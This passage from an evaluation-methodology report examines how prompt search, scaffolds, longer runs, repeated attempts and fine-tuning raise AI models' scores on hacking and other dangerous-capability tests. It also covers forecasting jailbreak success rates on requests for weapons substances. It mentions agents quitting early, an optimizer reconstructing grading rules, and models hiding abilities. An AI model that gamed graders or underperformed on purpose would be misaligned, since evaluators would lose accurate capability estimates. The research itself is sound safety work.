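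With a larger budget, the agent used more scores but a smaller share of the budget. Pushing it to continue worked badly. In one version, the software answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with a budget of 10,000 scores, the agent then said it had run out of ideas or already had the best answer, with more than half the budget left on average. In another version, the software did not let the agent finish until it had used 95% of the budget, and the agent used up the remainder by scoring its old prompts again in large batches.

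Replacing the agent each time it tried to submit helped more. A fresh copy took over with the best prompt so far, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier results. Combined with general advice on how to search, this roughly doubled the score at every budget. The most effective part of the advice was a short note that near-perfect scores were possible. With a budget of 1,000, that note alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412.

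The researchers knew the note was true. Evaluators usually don't know whether success on a dangerous task is possible, but they can still tell the model that it is, and so can an attacker. Evaluators also need to record how much of the budget the agent used, because an agent reported to have failed with a budget of 10,000 rollouts might have stopped after 3,000.

### Early estimates and what followed

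Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to put such gains on one scale, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise performance as much without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

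Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5. Chain-of-thought had gains above 9 on many benchmarks, and showing the model a few solved examples had a gain above 26 on one. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, though some methods required 100 times more compute for each answer. Davidson and colleagues took all their numbers from other papers, often as lower bounds, and had little confidence in any single one. The gains depend heavily on the task. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. Because later improvements might push a model over a dangerous threshold, they suggested starting protective measures at a lower level of capability, as a safety buffer.

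AISI's elicitation protocol still cites estimates of this kind. In a follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict future gains but described much of the work as guesswork. Developers have since built some of the original improvements into their models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users turn reasoning off. The factor of 9 for chain-of-thought is therefore a poor guide to what prompting could add to these models today.

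METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, separated the developer's contribution to scores from the evaluator's, using 195 tasks such as repairing a server or answering a hard research question. A simple agent solved 5% of them with GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training and 30% with the finished model. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did worse than METR's simple one, so a more elaborate scaffold can lower a score.

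Two years later METR found a gap close to zero. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It measured time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat the plain scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. Several competent scaffolds therefore performed about equally well, but the comparison doesn't show whether a better one exists. METR thought that extra prompting against giving up early might moderately help the two products.

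### The hacking challenges

The gaps in hacking tests were much larger. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original paper. Google DeepMind reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and a more sophisticated agent later reached 72 out of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported 81 out of 85. The paper came from Palisade Research, a group that studies the offensive abilities of AI.

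The headline jump from 29% to 95% overstates the effect of elicitation, because the models differed and Palisade had dropped 15 challenges that were broken or that its set-up couldn't support. But the paper also compares agents using the same model, GPT-4o, on the same 85 challenges. An agent in the original style solved 26 of them in one attempt and 43 in ten, while Palisade's agent solved 79 in five. Palisade's agent made a plan, wrote out its reasoning before each command, could see everything it had done, and had common hacking tools installed. The work took about five weeks.

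Some of those 79 may still overstate the model's ability. Turtayev and colleagues describe no held-out tasks, so they seem to have improved the agent on the same challenges they used to score it. The agent also occasionally guessed flags from other challenges, which suggests some solutions were in the training data. When they told it to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, although seven of those challenges were probably just easy. Researchers have since moved to harder tests for frontier models, while *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses InterCode-CTF for small models that run on local machines.

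Palisade next paid outsiders to do the elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions from March 2025 in which AI agents competed alongside human teams. The first had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes, and Palisade had aimed to make it hard enough that AI would solve about half the challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of the winning teams had spent about 500 hours developing its agent, and another had spent 17. A third entry was Claude Code, used off the shelf with a prompt about solving such challenges. Because the scores were so close to the maximum, the competition can't show how much the extra development time helped.

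The second competition was harder, with 62 challenges. The best agent solved 20. Palisade's own Claude Code agent solved only 5, because Palisade had not built it to connect to other machines and about two thirds of the challenges required that. An evaluator working alone could easily have attributed the low score to the model.

Crowdsourcing depends on who takes part. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted. Outsiders also keep working on elicitation uninvited once a model is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured.

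### Do newer models need less prompting?

Lightly prompted scores often fall short on brief, self-contained questions. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three model families on 218 Python programming tasks. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT model less than the older one, or even hurt its performance, while Qwen models continued to benefit. The newer GPT model was GPT-4o, which is now long out of date.

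*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested more recent models. Four families of optimizer, including GEPA, produced no significant gain on Qwen3.8-flash, which reasons before it answers. On a financial-analysis task, GEPA changed the model's score by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the standard search had only five practice examples and eight validation examples, and the model already solved all 60 problems on AIME, one of the outside benchmarks. In the replication by Giummarra and colleagues, GEPA raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen3.8-27B.

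Yang and Li's own results also include an exception, in which GEPA raised GPT-6's score on the same financial task by 0.14. They attribute about a quarter of that gain to the optimizer reconstructing the grading rules from feedback on failed attempts, and the rest to better instructions. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which covers eight models, optimization lifted Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite above two that had started ahead of it. In other settings, three searches found nothing better than the original prompt.

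The trend is weaker for agents on long tasks. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and writing code. Each model ran in three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one that wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs affected by a technical fault in Anthropic's interface.

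| Model | Easier tasks (Level 1) | Harder tasks (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held for the Claude models on the easier tasks and failed on the harder ones, where Opus went from 56% in the simple loop to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 28-point gap is uncertain, partly because the simple loop used different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference. If the faulty runs count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, which is not how most people would run them. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that a stronger model makes elicitation unnecessary. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases in data from another collection of agent benchmarks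 where the choice of scaffold mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

### Why the gaps differ

Some large gaps mostly reflect a weak baseline. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved 14.7% of 300 simulated telecom support tasks with reasoning off and 83.3% with reasoning set to high, all on tasks that GPT-4o had already failed. One round of written guidance based on the failures raised the score to 98.3%, but the guidance was specific to each task, so this result doesn't show how well the model would do on new ones. The reasoning setting alone added nearly 70 points, so evaluators who want an upper bound should not leave it off. Starting a prompt search from the lower score would also greatly exaggerate the search's benefit.

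Formatting failures take little effort to fix and can lower scores by a surprisingly large amount. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Aali and colleagues raised o3 Mini from 57.6% to 66.6% and Llama from 40.4% to 55.8% just by putting HELM's instruction into DSPy's format. When Turtayev and colleagues turned off the feature that made GPT-4o issue its commands in a fixed format, their agent lost 8 of its 81 solved challenges, more than it lost when they removed the planning step or the extra hacking tools.

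Agents can stop early because they choose to quit, as the poetry agents did, or because the test cuts them off. In the original InterCode-CTF set-up, agents often found the flag but reached the ten-turn limit before they could submit it. Prompts can do little about a hard limit, and the remedy is a larger run budget. When Yang and Li capped a model's output at 150 tokens, its score fell to 0.15, and none of their optimizers could raise it.

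Finally, the model may lack the knowledge or skill. Yang and Li chose 90 very hard exam questions, and the model could answer about 10% of them. GEPA used the failures to generate sensible rules about chemical notation and approximation methods in physics, but the model did no better on held-out questions.

It can be hard to tell a lack of skill from other causes of failure. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples include refusals, bad formatting and giving up with tokens to spare. An attentive person without subject expertise should be able to spot and correct such a failure. METR advises evaluators to fix every spurious failure or count the run as a success. Evaluators may leave failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, if they have made an honest effort on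 practice tasks.

METR presents these categories as informed guesses it had not tested. Applying them can also take longer than a release schedule allows. After about ten days with OpenAI's o1, evaluators were still seeing many failures that looked fixable, and they could not confidently put an upper bound on its abilities.

Missing knowledge is a borderline case. METR would have the prompt supply a few generally useful facts, but not hints about one particular task. A real attacker with a single target has no reason to leave those hints out.

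### What carries over to dangerous tasks

A gap of 6 points on HELM could underestimate or overestimate the gap on a dangerous task. Developers train their models heavily on mathematics, coding and office work, and METR points out that more easy improvement may remain on tasks nobody has trained for. But if a task depends on specialist knowledge the model doesn't have, a prompt search could add almost nothing. We can't tell from ordinary benchmarks which of these applies to a given weapon or attack.

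Almost all the direct evidence comes from hacking evaluations, and much of it is old or uses easy tasks. Project Naptime's work on buffer overflows and Palisade's on InterCode-CTF both date from 2024. They changed tools, scaffolds and the number of attempts along with the prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of prompt search. None of the studies described here ran a prompt optimizer on tasks related to biological or chemical weapons.

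Chester (2026) ran GEPA on a hacking agent in *Prompt Engineering for Security Agents*, a small demonstration from the security company SpecterOps. The experiment used GPT-5.5-Cyber, a budget of 250 runs, and ten web-hacking challenges, seven for practice and three for validation. The agent already solved all three validation challenges with the simple starting prompt, so the search could only make it faster. Its score, which rewarded quick solutions, rose by about 0.03 and 0.05 on two of the validation challenges and fell by 0.005 on the third.

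GEPA's final prompt was many times longer than the original. It contained general advice on web hacking and notes on particular practice challenges, including the exact file to look for in one of them. Chester attributes this overfitting to the tiny set of challenges. The experiment shows that the tools run without trouble on hacking tasks, but it could not measure how much capability a lightly prompted test would miss, because the baseline had already succeeded.

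## Should the money go to prompts, longer runs, more attempts or fine-tuning?

To get more out of the same model, an evaluator could spend money on longer runs, more attempts at each task, a rebuilt scaffold or fine-tuning instead of a prompt search. How these uses compare depends largely on what one run costs and whether the attacker in question gets a second try.

### Five ways to spend eight GPU hours

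The most direct comparison comes from Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University. They measured how far each of five improvements could raise a hacking agent's score if a hypothetical attacker had eight hours on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36 to rent. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, and they tested it on 36 held-out InterCode-CTF challenges. They allowed no outside help, so the same model had to attempt the challenges, write the new prompts and redesign its own scaffold.

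Without any improvement, the agent solved 58% of the challenges in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, where a round is one exchange with the machine.

| Use of the compute | What changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Nothing; the agent starts again from scratch | 8 hours pay for up to 33 attempts at each challenge |
| Longer runs | The agent gets more rounds before it has to stop | 2.53 hours for one attempt of 40 rounds, after which extra rounds added nothing |
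| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model adds advice to the prompt for its next try at the same challenge | 8 hours pay for up to 15 attempts at each challenge |
| Self-training | The attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs | 7.1 hours, including one pass through the test |
| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites the agent's working procedure and tries it on the 54 practice challenges | About 2 hours for each new version, plus 1.33 hours to test the best one |

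Prompt refinement did best within the budget, ahead of plain repetition. With it, the agent solved over 81% of the challenges, more than 40% above the baseline.

After ten attempts, however, prompt refinement was less than one challenge ahead of plain repetition. With refinement, the average number of unsolved challenges, out of 36, fell from 16.2 after the first attempt to 6.7 after the tenth. With plain repetition, it fell from 15.1 to 7.3. Some of the benefit of refinement came from fixing badly formatted output that the scaffold couldn't read. This problem ended 2.9 challenges in the first round of attempts and only 0.2 in the tenth. A current frontier model probably makes few such mistakes and would gain less from refinement.

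Longer runs helped only where the model already had some of the skill. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 rounds to 30, average failures on InterCode-CTF fell from 18.7 to 15.1 out of 36. On Cybench, a harder set of 40 challenges, they fell from 38.0 to 37.5. The agent often got stuck and used the extra rounds to repeat the same command.

Self-training needed surprisingly little data. One pass through the practice challenges produced 33 successful runs, and fine-tuning on those improved the agent's results on the held-out challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. Training for twice as long raised the single-attempt score on the practice set but made the attempts more alike, so a large number of attempts solved fewer challenges. The method also needs successes to learn from. If the model never solves a practice task, the attacker has nothing to train on. (Fine-tuning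 can also bring out abilities that a model is hiding, which none of the other four uses is designed to do.)

### Targets that reset and targets that don't

Repeated attempts and this kind of prompt refinement work only on targets that an attacker can reset. On a live system that locks intruders out, the agent gets one attempt and can't undo a bad move during it, so the attacker has to spend on preparation, such as fine-tuning, a better scaffold or a general prompt like those GEPA produces.

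Eight GPU hours allow little preparation. One round of self-training uses nearly all of them, and by the table's figures the same budget covers about three new versions of the workflow. Wei and colleagues conclude that at small budgets most of the added risk is to targets that attackers can reset, and they recommend assessing these separately from targets that attackers can't reset. A bigger budget would narrow the difference, because the attacker can reuse the preparation against every later target.

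The distinction between one-shot and resettable problems is also blurry. Attackers can study a live system and build a replica to practise on, which makes much of a one-shot problem resettable. An attacker who only needs to break into one of a hundred similar companies effectively has a hundred first attempts. So a low score on a single attempt is reassuring only if the attacker has one target and can't copy it.

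### Longer runs on newer models

The limit of 40 useful rounds applied to a 2024 model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer runs on newer models. The team, based at AISI, ran three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. It also reused AISI's earlier data from two hacking tests on ten models, including Mythos Preview.

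Every run on the five main benchmarks used the same simple scaffold. When the record of a run exceeded the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a second model ended the run if the answers kept repeating. Each model had five runs on each task under each of two feedback conditions. The table gives the usual and new token limits for each benchmark and the average gain across models.

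| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
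| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens bringing no gain, since the new limit was more than 600 times the usual one. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

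AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research for a wider audience, reports a larger gain on software. Performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found smaller gains partly because they measured from the top of the range that evaluators normally use, 7.3 million tokens for one benchmark and 16 million for the other, and most of the improvement comes before that. The 25% is probably also a relative increase, not 25 percentage points, because the summary gives 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where the paper found gains of about 12 points.

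The lower end of the normal range is under 1 million tokens for both software benchmarks. An evaluator who stops there could miss a good deal of the model's capability, while one who already allows 16 million would gain almost nothing by doubling the limit. Whether longer runs are worth paying for on a given benchmark therefore depends on the current limit.

Longer runs helped more consistently on hacking tests. On AISI's set of 71 CTFs, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. AISI also found that models released since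 November 2025 made better use of large budgets than older models, many of which levelled off quickly.

The longest test is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expected scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. An evaluator who had capped these runs at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attack, however many times they repeated the test.

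### One long run or ten short ones?

Evaluators can use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues used their existing runs to compare one run with the whole token budget against ten runs with a tenth each, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the six models at the new token limits.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten short runs pull ahead |
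|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1 | 78.4 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget across several runs helps even when the budget is small if a model can answer the question in one go. On tasks that need many steps, it helps only once each run is long enough to make progress. The Last Ones is an extreme case. If no model can finish it with less than 30 million tokens, ten runs of 10 million will all fail, while three runs of 33 million might succeed.

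On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. The newer models seem to be better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes within a run, so starting over helps them less. With only six models and, for FrontierMath, twelve problems, this is only a tendency. But it suggests that adding attempts while keeping a low token limit will help less with each generation of models.

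The figures for ten runs also assume that someone can pick out the successful one. A hacker usually can, but a person with ten different answers to a medical question may have no way to tell which is best, and would then gain much less than the 28 extra points in the table.

### Telling the model whether it was right

In one feedback condition, the model received a message after each submission saying whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, giving its score). In the other, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to how many tasks the models eventually solved.

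Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam probably comes from guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to limit this, but when the answer is short and exact, a model can still rule out one candidate and try the next. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions models needed. They reached 90% of their total improvement after 5 submissions with feedback and 14 without it.

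Whether an evaluator should give feedback depends on whether the attacker would have it. Feedback is realistic for hacking, but somebody working on a biological weapon might wait weeks for a laboratory result, so instant feedback on a biology test could overstate how much the model helps them. Even the condition without feedback was generous, because the researchers counted the best answer in each run. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

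This gives prompt search an advantage that the token studies don't measure. Prompt search needs a verifier only on the practice tasks, while repeated attempts need one on the real target every time. So a better prompt may help an attacker more than a hundred extra attempts would if they have practice problems with known answers but can't check results on the real target.

### What a prompt search costs when runs are expensive

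Researchers developed prompt optimizers on tasks where a rollout costs next to nothing. In Agrawal and colleagues' main experiment, GEPA's searches used 3,936 rollouts on average. Depending on the price per rollout, that many can be a trivial expense or the largest one in an evaluation. The table shows their cost at three prices, along with the cost of a small search of 250 rollouts and of the 24,000 rollouts that the same experiment gave to reinforcement learning. It leaves out the cost of writing prompts and of the training itself.

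| Price of one rollout | 250 rollouts | 3,936 rollouts (GEPA's average) | 24,000 rollouts (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $2.50 | $39 | $240 |
| $1 | $250 | $3,936 | $24,000 |
| $10 | $2,500 | $39,360 | $240,000 |

Actual prices have been at both ends of this range. Six GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total, or less than half a cent per rollout if they were about as long as the searches on Qwen3 8B. At the other end, AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests alongside AISI, paid under $1 per run on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

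Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 CTFs makes 355 runs, or roughly $3,550 at $10 a run. A GEPA search of average length on the same kind of task would cost as much as eleven of these evaluations. The same money could instead pay for about 55 attempts at every challenge, or for five attempts with a token limit around eleven times higher, if costs rise in proportion to the limit.

For long hacking tasks, I expect a higher limit on run length to be the better first use of the money, because a run that stops too early will fail however good its prompt is.

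Longer tasks also require more tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Longer runs also increase the number of tokens needed for prompt search, because each rollout in the search uses more.

Evaluators can avoid much of this expense by searching on shorter practice tasks or a cheaper model, then testing only the winning prompt at full length. They can also choose an optimizer that needs fewer rollouts. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple agent with tools for testing prompts and reflecting on errors matched or beat specialised optimizers with two to seven times fewer rollouts. If that saving applied to GEPA's average, the $39,360 search would cost between about $5,600 and $19,700.

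The cheapest option is to have a coding agent go through the logged runs, which cost Singh and colleagues about $1.60. It would cost more for hacking runs, whose logs are much longer than those of customer-service calls, but should still cost little compared with the runs themselves. The high price of runs is therefore a much stronger argument against optimizers that use thousands of rollouts than against improving the prompt at all.

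A prompt can also increase the number of tokens a model uses during its runs. Over the whole telecom help desk test, the model read 20.1 million tokens with SkillOpt's prompt and 11.9 million with GEPA's.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a run length by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the limit rises, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that would fail anyway. Suppose ten short runs at $2 each produce two successes, and ten long runs at $10 each produce five. The cost per success is $10 for the short runs and $20 for the long ones. A criminal trying to save money would choose the short runs, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound should pay for the long ones, because the short ones miss three of the five successes.

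### The comparison nobody has made

Singh and colleagues come closest to comparing prompts with run length on a recent model. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off, the same model with the coding agent's written rules, and the model with reasoning turned on and no rules. Scores are percentages.

| Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with rules | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 56.7 | 83.3 | 71.3 |
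| Retail help desk | 32.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Telecom help desk | 19.2 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 61.3 |

The rules scored higher than reasoning on two tasks and lower on the other two, and with them the model wrote far less, at most about 800 tokens per task compared with 1,600 to 3,700. Rules can replace some of the thinking that a model would otherwise repeat on every task, such as deciding which diagnostic test to run next. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the reasoning scores came from an earlier round of experiments with a different set-up for the spreadsheets, and the costs were not equal. The researchers also did not report a score for rules and reasoning together, which is the combination a serious attacker would use.

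Prompts can also matter on long tasks. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimized GPT-5's prompt for TerminalBench. GEPA raised the score from 35.6% to 42.2%, and an agent that planned its own search raised it to 53.3% with the same number of calls to GPT-5. That gain of almost 18 points is hard to compare with the 1.3 points that McFadyen and colleagues got from longer runs on the same benchmark, because McFadyen's runs were already very long at the starting point and Li and colleagues did not test a higher token limit for GPT-5.

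Neither study compares all five uses of compute on a current model. Wei and colleagues gave each use the same amount of compute, but they tested a 2024 model on challenges written for high-school students. McFadyen and colleagues tested much stronger models, which have since been overtaken, and varied only the length and number of runs. They kept the scaffold simple, did no fine-tuning, and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

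None of these studies compares prompt search, longer runs, more attempts and fine-tuning at equal cost on a current frontier model, scored on held-out dangerous-capability tasks. Such an experiment would need separate results for targets that reset and targets that don't, because the ranking could easily differ. At AISI's average price, 1,000 runs for each of the four uses would cost about $40,000 before any training costs, roughly the price of the single GEPA search in the example.

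<!-- Notes for the editor, not for print.
1. The cyber-range gain of "up to 59%" from 10M to 100M tokens is left out. It appears only on page S9, and the researcher asked for your confirmation that S9 may be cited, because the tool had marked the paper's full text "not to be used". No confirmation was in the material. If you approve it, it belongs in the paragraph on The Last Ones.
2. One sentence in the cost section slipped into the first person ("I would expect the higher limit..."). Please replace it with: "For long hacking tasks, the higher limit is probably the better first purchase, because a run that stops too early fails whatever its prompt." -->

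## Can a small search predict what a larger one would find?

Large prompt searches on long tasks can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so evaluators would like to run a small search and predict what a larger one would find. This works fairly well when the larger search would only do more of the same thing, but badly when it would use earlier failures to choose new prompts, as prompt optimizers do.

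### Repeating the same attempt

The simplest case is one task, one fixed prompt and independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.1%, an evaluator who stops after 30 attempts has a 3% chance of seeing at least one success, while an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance.

After 30 failures in a row, the model might still succeed nearly one time in ten. Setting the same formula, (1 − p)^30, equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of p = 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row. At $10 a run, roughly what AISI paid for its long hacking runs, that would cost about $30,000 for one task.

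The limit also applies only to the prompt that the evaluator tried, since a different prompt has its own p.

### From one task to a whole test

On a test with many tasks, the average score usually climbs much more slowly than the formula for a single task would suggest. Researchers often fit it with

average pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^(−b)),

where a is negative and b is positive. With a = −1.2 and b = 0.3, for example, the average is 30% for one attempt, 55% for 10, 74% for 100 and 86% for 1,000. (Wei and colleagues print b as negative, which must be a slip, because the score would then fall as attempts increased.)

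*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slow climb to the hardest tasks. On each task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But some tasks have such a small chance of success per attempt, p, that they stay unsolved for thousands of attempts, and at large k these tasks determine the average. The formula holds when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics problems and in attempts to jailbreak commercial models. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was an exception. Every harmful prompt got through within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very hard cases to slow the average, and the success rate rose faster than the formula allows.

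A model's success rate can appear to level off when a test mixes easy and very hard tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in one half of the test on any attempt, and a 0.1% chance for each task in the other half. On average, it would solve 50.4% of all tasks within 10 attempts per task and 51.5% within 30, but 99.7% within 5,000.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why the usual way of fitting such curves often misleads. Researchers typically plot the early results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. But the points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the straight-line pattern may begin only at a k larger than anyone tested. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies across tasks by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve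 for quantities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes and failures on each task. They then calculate pass@k from that distribution. They also use most of the samples on the hardest tasks, because extra attempts at an easy task add almost no information about pass@k at large k. With 10,000 samples for a whole test, this method predicted the results of 10,000 samples per task far better than earlier methods did.

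The method is least useful when a dangerous-capability evaluation produces no successes, because the best-fitting distribution then sets every task's success probability p to zero and predicts that all further attempts will fail. After even one success, the forecast can be too high instead. A beta distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the forecast approaches 100% as the number of attempts k grows, even if some of the tasks are impossible for the model.

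### Forecasting the best of many prompts

A prompt search tries different prompts, so an evaluator also needs to know how good the best prompt from a larger search would be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) approaches this problem with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

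The forecasting method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the prompt produces the harmful output on a given try. A prompt that has failed every time so far may still have a probability of 0.1%. The method extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of prompts to larger samples. In its model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the best prompt by the same factor.

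Suppose the best prompt in 100 works 0.1% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. If p is the success rate, −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or two thirds of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 would work 4.6% of the time and the best in 100,000 would work 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a helpful-only version of Claude generate 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

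Two of the four models in these tests were commercial models trained to refuse such requests, and the other two were their base models, which lacked that training. The models only had to produce a short piece of harmful information, and difficult skills may not follow the same pattern. The method also needs an accurate probability for each prompt, including prompts that almost always fail. Jones and colleagues could usually estimate this from the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful sentence. That shortcut isn't available for an agent that has to break into a network. Estimating the probabilities for 1,000 prompts with 100 runs each, at $10 a run, would cost $1 million.

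Machine-learning researchers have a cheaper tool for showing how results depend on the size of a search. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, take the scores from all the settings that a researcher tried and calculate the expected best score among n of them chosen at random:

E[best of n] = Σ v·(F(v)^n − G(v)^n),

where the sum runs over the distinct scores v, F(v) is the share of scores at or below v, and G(v) is the share strictly below it.

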